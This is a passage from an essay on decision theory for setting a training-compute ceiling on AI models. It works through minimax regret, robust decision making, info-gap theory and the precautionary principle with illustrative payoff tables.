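In a 1951 review of Wald's book, Savage argued for minimizing the worst regret, the shortfall from what one could have achieved, rather than the worst outcome. If danger begins above 10^27, for example, the best ceiling is 10^27, with a payoff of 3. An authority that chose 10^24 gets 0 and has a regret of 3.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Danger at 10^24.5 | Danger at 10^25.5 | Danger at 10^26.5 | Danger above 10^27 | Largest regret |
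|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | **3** |
| 10^25 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 10^26 | 20 | 21 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| 10^27 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 0 | 22 |

Minimax regret also picks 10^24, the ceiling with the smallest number in the last column. Unlike maximin, it counts the benefits the authority gives up, but these total at most 3, and a catastrophe is a loss of 20. If that loss were less than 3, minimax regret would pick 10^25, while maximin would still pick 10^24.

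The economist Charles Manski has done much to revive the rule for public policy. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), he argues that a policy with a small maximum regret is close to the best one whatever the truth is. Only the 10^24 ceiling in the table has this attractive property, and only because the benefits are so small compared with the loss.

If the authority removes the case of danger at 10^24.5 from the table, the largest regret for a ceiling of 10^25 drops from 20 to 2. The largest regret for 10^24 stays at 3, so the minimax regret choice changes to 10^25. The maximin choice also changes to 10^25, because that ceiling now guarantees a payoff of 1. If the authority also removes danger at 10^25.5, both rules choose 10^26.

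The choice of cap now depends on which cases are on the list, rather than on their probabilities. This is cruder, since a case is either on the list or off it, and a listed case with a 2% chance counts as much as one with a 70% chance. Manski accepts that the list is subjective and asks that it be credible. But two officials who disagree about whether a danger at 10^24.5 is credible are having much the same argument as two who disagree about whether its probability is 2% or zero.

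Herman Chernoff raised the standard objection to minimax regret in 1954, which is that the choice between two options can depend on a third that nobody would pick. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe is 2.5 instead of 20. The largest regrets are then 3 for a ceiling of 10^24, 2.5 for 10^25, 3.5 for 10^26 and 4.5 for 10^27, so the rule gives 10^25. Without the 10^27 option, the largest regret for 10^24 falls to 2 and the rule gives 10^24 instead. A negotiator who wanted a looser treaty could therefore get one by making an extreme proposal that was sure to be rejected.

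Manski replies that this inconsistency matters only if it makes people worse off, and it never forces them to choose an option that another matches or beats in every case. The economist Amartya Sen has also argued that such consistency has no value independent of context. Savage's defense may suit a treaty best. He argued that a group whose members assign different probabilities can use minimax regret as a compromise that doesn't depart too far from any member's opinion, and that it is not strange for a compromise to shift when a new option appears that some members like. By 1961, though, Savage had given up on minimax as a foundation for statistics and called it an acknowledged failure.

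Manski shows that when a planner doesn't know which of two medical treatments is better, following minimax regret always means giving each treatment to some of the patients. This avoids giving everyone the worse treatment and produces evidence on both. An authority can't spread its risk across developers in this way, because one dangerous run is enough to cause the catastrophe.

### Good enough under many models

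The remaining approach is to look for a ceiling that does acceptably under many assumptions, rather than trying to find the best one. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for doing this called robust decision making. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) explain the method in *Tough enough?* using a study of carbon taxes and subsidies for energy-saving technology.

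The analysts first built a computer model of the economy and chose three policies to compare: taxes alone, subsidies alone, and both together. They set a plausible range for each uncertain number in the model and used a search algorithm to find 1,611 combinations that represented the whole range. Then they picked the five numbers that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret as these varied. The combined policy performed well if people differed in their preferences and if the new technology got cheaper or better understood with use. The last step is to search for futures in which the favored policy fails and use them to design a better one.

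The ceiling example is small enough to work by hand. It has nine futures, each combining one of three sets of probabilities with a catastrophe loss of 10, 20 or 50. The probabilities are the authority's own, those from the illustrative curve, and those from Cotra's hypotheses with threefold yearly progress. For the last two sets, we assume that danger does not begin below 10^24. The table shows how far each ceiling's expected value falls below that of the best ceiling. Gaps of 0.5 or less count as good enough and are in bold.

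| Probabilities | Cost of catastrophe | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authority's | 10 | 0.8 | **0.0** | **0** | 1.7 |
| The authority's | 20 | 0.6 | **0** | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| The authority's | 50 | **0** | **0.0** | 3.2 | 12.9 |
| Illustrative curve | 10 | **0.2** | **0** | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Illustrative curve | 20 | **0** | **0.5** | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| Illustrative curve | 50 | **0** | 2.6 | 10.2 | 22.9 |
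| Cotra's hypotheses | 10 | 1.6 | 0.9 | **0.4** | **0** |
| Cotra's hypotheses | 20 | 0.7 | **0.2** | **0** | **0.1** |
| Cotra's hypotheses | 50 | **0** | **0.2** | 1.0 | 2.5 |

A ceiling of 10^25 is good enough in seven of the nine futures, 10^24 in five, 10^26 in three and 10^27 in two. So 10^25 is the robust choice, although its largest gap, 2.6, is worse than the 1.6 for 10^24.

Mogensen and Thorstad compare this kind of counting to approval voting, in which each voter approves as many candidates as they like. They raise two objections that also apply here. First, no one specifies how to decide what counts as good enough. Second, counting futures may treat each one as equally likely, which would bring back the probabilities the method was meant to avoid. The result can therefore depend largely on which futures are listed. If the three rows with a cost of 10 are replaced by three with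 a cost of 100, a ceiling of 10^24 is good enough in seven futures and 10^25 in only five.

Lempert's method is more useful for finding better options than for choosing among bad ones. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, tried it on a similar problem, in which a town wants to release pollution into a lake without crossing an unknown level that would ruin the water, perhaps permanently. They compared expected value, precaution and three versions of robustness: giving up some performance to depend less on assumptions, doing acceptably across many futures, and keeping options open. All three versions led to similar strategies. Robust strategies could be better than the calculated optimum when uncertainty was deep and there were many options to choose from. Four fixed ceilings are few options by that standard. An analyst who saw 10^25 fail in the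 future with the illustrative curve and a cost of 50 would look for another option to add, such as closer inspection of runs above 10^24.

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory out of work on the reliability of machines. The Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* describes it as a way to find how far data and models can be wrong before a decision no longer gives an adequate result. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (2011), which Ben-Haim co-wrote, argues that when probabilities mean little, this tolerance for error is a better standard than maximizing.

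The choice of ceiling depends on the expected value the authority requires. Suppose the authority fears that its three danger probabilities are all too low by the same factor, k. A ceiling of 10^25 then has an expected value of 1 − 0.42k. If the authority requires at least 0.3, 10^25 is adequate as long as k is below about 1.7, and no other ceiling is adequate even if the estimates are right. If it only wants to avoid an expected loss, 10^24 is adequate however large k is, while 10^25 is adequate only if k is below about 2.4.

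Ben-Haim says that info-gap differs from worst-case methods because the user never has to say how wrong the model is. Moshe Sniedovich, the method's most persistent critic, answers in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) that its measure of robustness is mathematically a case of Wald's maximin. A more practical worry for a compute cap is that the method measures outward from a best estimate, which helps little if the estimate is far off. On the illustrative curve, danger just above 10^24 is about 3.5 times as likely as the authority thinks, which is already more error than a ceiling of 10^25 can tolerate.

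### The precautionary principle

Outside decision theory, people who want to be careful usually appeal to the precautionary principle, or "better safe than sorry". Governments agreed at Rio in 1992 on a mild version, which says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Any of the four ceilings could satisfy that. A group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists who met at Wingspread in 1998 went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. By that standard, a developer who wanted to exceed 10^24 FLOP would first have to show that doing so was safe.

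Neither version is a decision rule, and philosophers disagree about which rule it should be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Sven Ove Hansson chose maximin, because precaution means avoiding the worst, while Chisholm and Clarke chose minimax regret, because it also counts forgone benefits. Stephen Gardiner would use maximin, but only if four conditions hold:

- nobody can estimate the likelihoods with any confidence
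- people care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees
- the options it rejects could have unacceptable outcomes
- the threats are realistic

For a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, it is easy to accept that there are no reliable likelihoods, because the estimates differ so widely. Someone who expects extinction will also find the other ceilings' outcomes unacceptable. People disagree mainly about the other two conditions. Someone who expects larger models to cure diseases cares a lot about gains above the minimum. Someone who has watched developers train models with more than 10^26 FLOP may not find danger at 10^24.5 realistic, although better methods or later modification could still make it realistic.

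Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy, because most other rules would then agree with maximin. In the example, if each order of magnitude were worth 0.4 instead of 1, so that people cared less about the gains, expected value would also pick 10^24. The principle then doesn't help with the hard cases, in which caution means giving up a lot. *There is no core to precaution* rejects the search for a single rule and points to the variety of precautions that navigators use.

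The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more damaging argument in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), which is that a strong version of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each creates some risk. He says people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the dangers. They feel losses more than forgone gains, tend to think of nature as kind, and overlook the side effects of regulation.

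The same thing happens in the example if we add a fifth case, in which a pandemic is coming that only a model trained above 10^24 FLOP could stop, and no model below 10^27 is dangerous. A ceiling of 10^24 now also has a worst outcome of −20, so all four ceilings have the same worst outcome and maximin can't choose between them. Under minimax regret, the largest regret for 10^24 rises to 23, because the authority gets −20 when it could have had 3, so the rule picks 10^25. Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so adding this speculative pandemic raises the ceiling tenfold however unlikely it is.

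A common reply to Sunstein is to ignore any threat whose evidence falls below a set standard. Steel points out that this isn't enough, because the evidence that the precaution itself causes harm may also meet the standard. He relies instead on proportionality. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* divides this into two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that a version of the principle not recommend against the same precaution it recommends. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test.

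Suppose the evidence for danger at 10^25.5 is fairly good, and the evidence for danger at 10^24.5 and for the pandemic is thin. An authority could then act only on threats with fairly good evidence. The principle would require a ceiling low enough to avoid danger at 10^25.5 and give no reason to reject it. Both 10^24 and 10^25 are low enough, and efficiency favors 10^25. I think this answers the charge of paralysis, but only when the evidence for the danger is better than the evidence against the precaution. If the two are equally good, consistency rules out the ceiling, and the authority has to compare the sizes and chances of the two harms.

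### Ever lower ceilings

The example gives no reason for making 10^24 the lowest ceiling. We could add a ceiling of 10^23, with a payoff of −1 for the benefits it gives up, and a case in which danger begins at 10^23.5. The worst outcome would then be −20 for 10^24 and −1 for 10^23, so the maximin choice would drop to 10^23. Adding a ceiling of 10^22 and a case in which danger begins at 10^22.5 would lower it again.

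If each step down continues to give up 1 unit of benefit, maximin keeps lowering the ceiling until the lost benefits equal the loss from the catastrophe. If that loss is 20, maximin would lower the ceiling to 10^5 FLOP, far less than any chip does in a thousandth of a second. If the catastrophe is extinction and the loss has no limit, maximin never stops lowering the ceiling. Minimax regret also lowers the ceiling, but stops sooner, at 10^16 FLOP, because it in effect counts forgone benefits twice, once in the regret of the low ceiling and once in the smaller loss from exceeding it. One H100 can do 10^16 operations in about ten seconds, so this ceiling is no practical help.

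The most natural way to stop the descent is to exclude cases that nobody should take seriously. Hopster writes that scholars of the precautionary principle agree at least that precaution is warranted only against realistic possibilities. But someone has to decide which possibilities are realistic, and that requires estimating probabilities, even though maximin is meant for people who don't have them. If the authority ignores any case with a chance below 1%, danger at 10^24.5 stays on the list and maximin gives a cap of 10^24. If it ignores any case below 5%, danger at 10^24.5 is dropped and the cap rises to 10^25.

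Experience can rule out some cases without a formal estimate. Developers have trained many models with around 10^24 FLOP, so a danger at 10^23.5 with today's methods looks far-fetched. But they have also trained models above 10^25 and 10^26, so the same argument would rule out most of the other cases. Anyone who keeps 10^24.5 as a possible danger point but drops 10^23.5 has to explain why experience rules out only the lower figure. MIRI could point to secret research and to methods that don't exist yet, but those would make the lower figure more likely too.

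The authority could also refuse to set the ceiling below the level at which the lost benefits become unacceptable, but that brings back the comparison of gains and losses that maximin avoids. A lower limit based on enforcement is easier to defend, because it depends on what inspectors can detect and not on anyone's view of the danger. Inspectors probably could not detect runs much below 10^22 FLOP, so a lower ceiling would be unenforceable and does not belong in the table.
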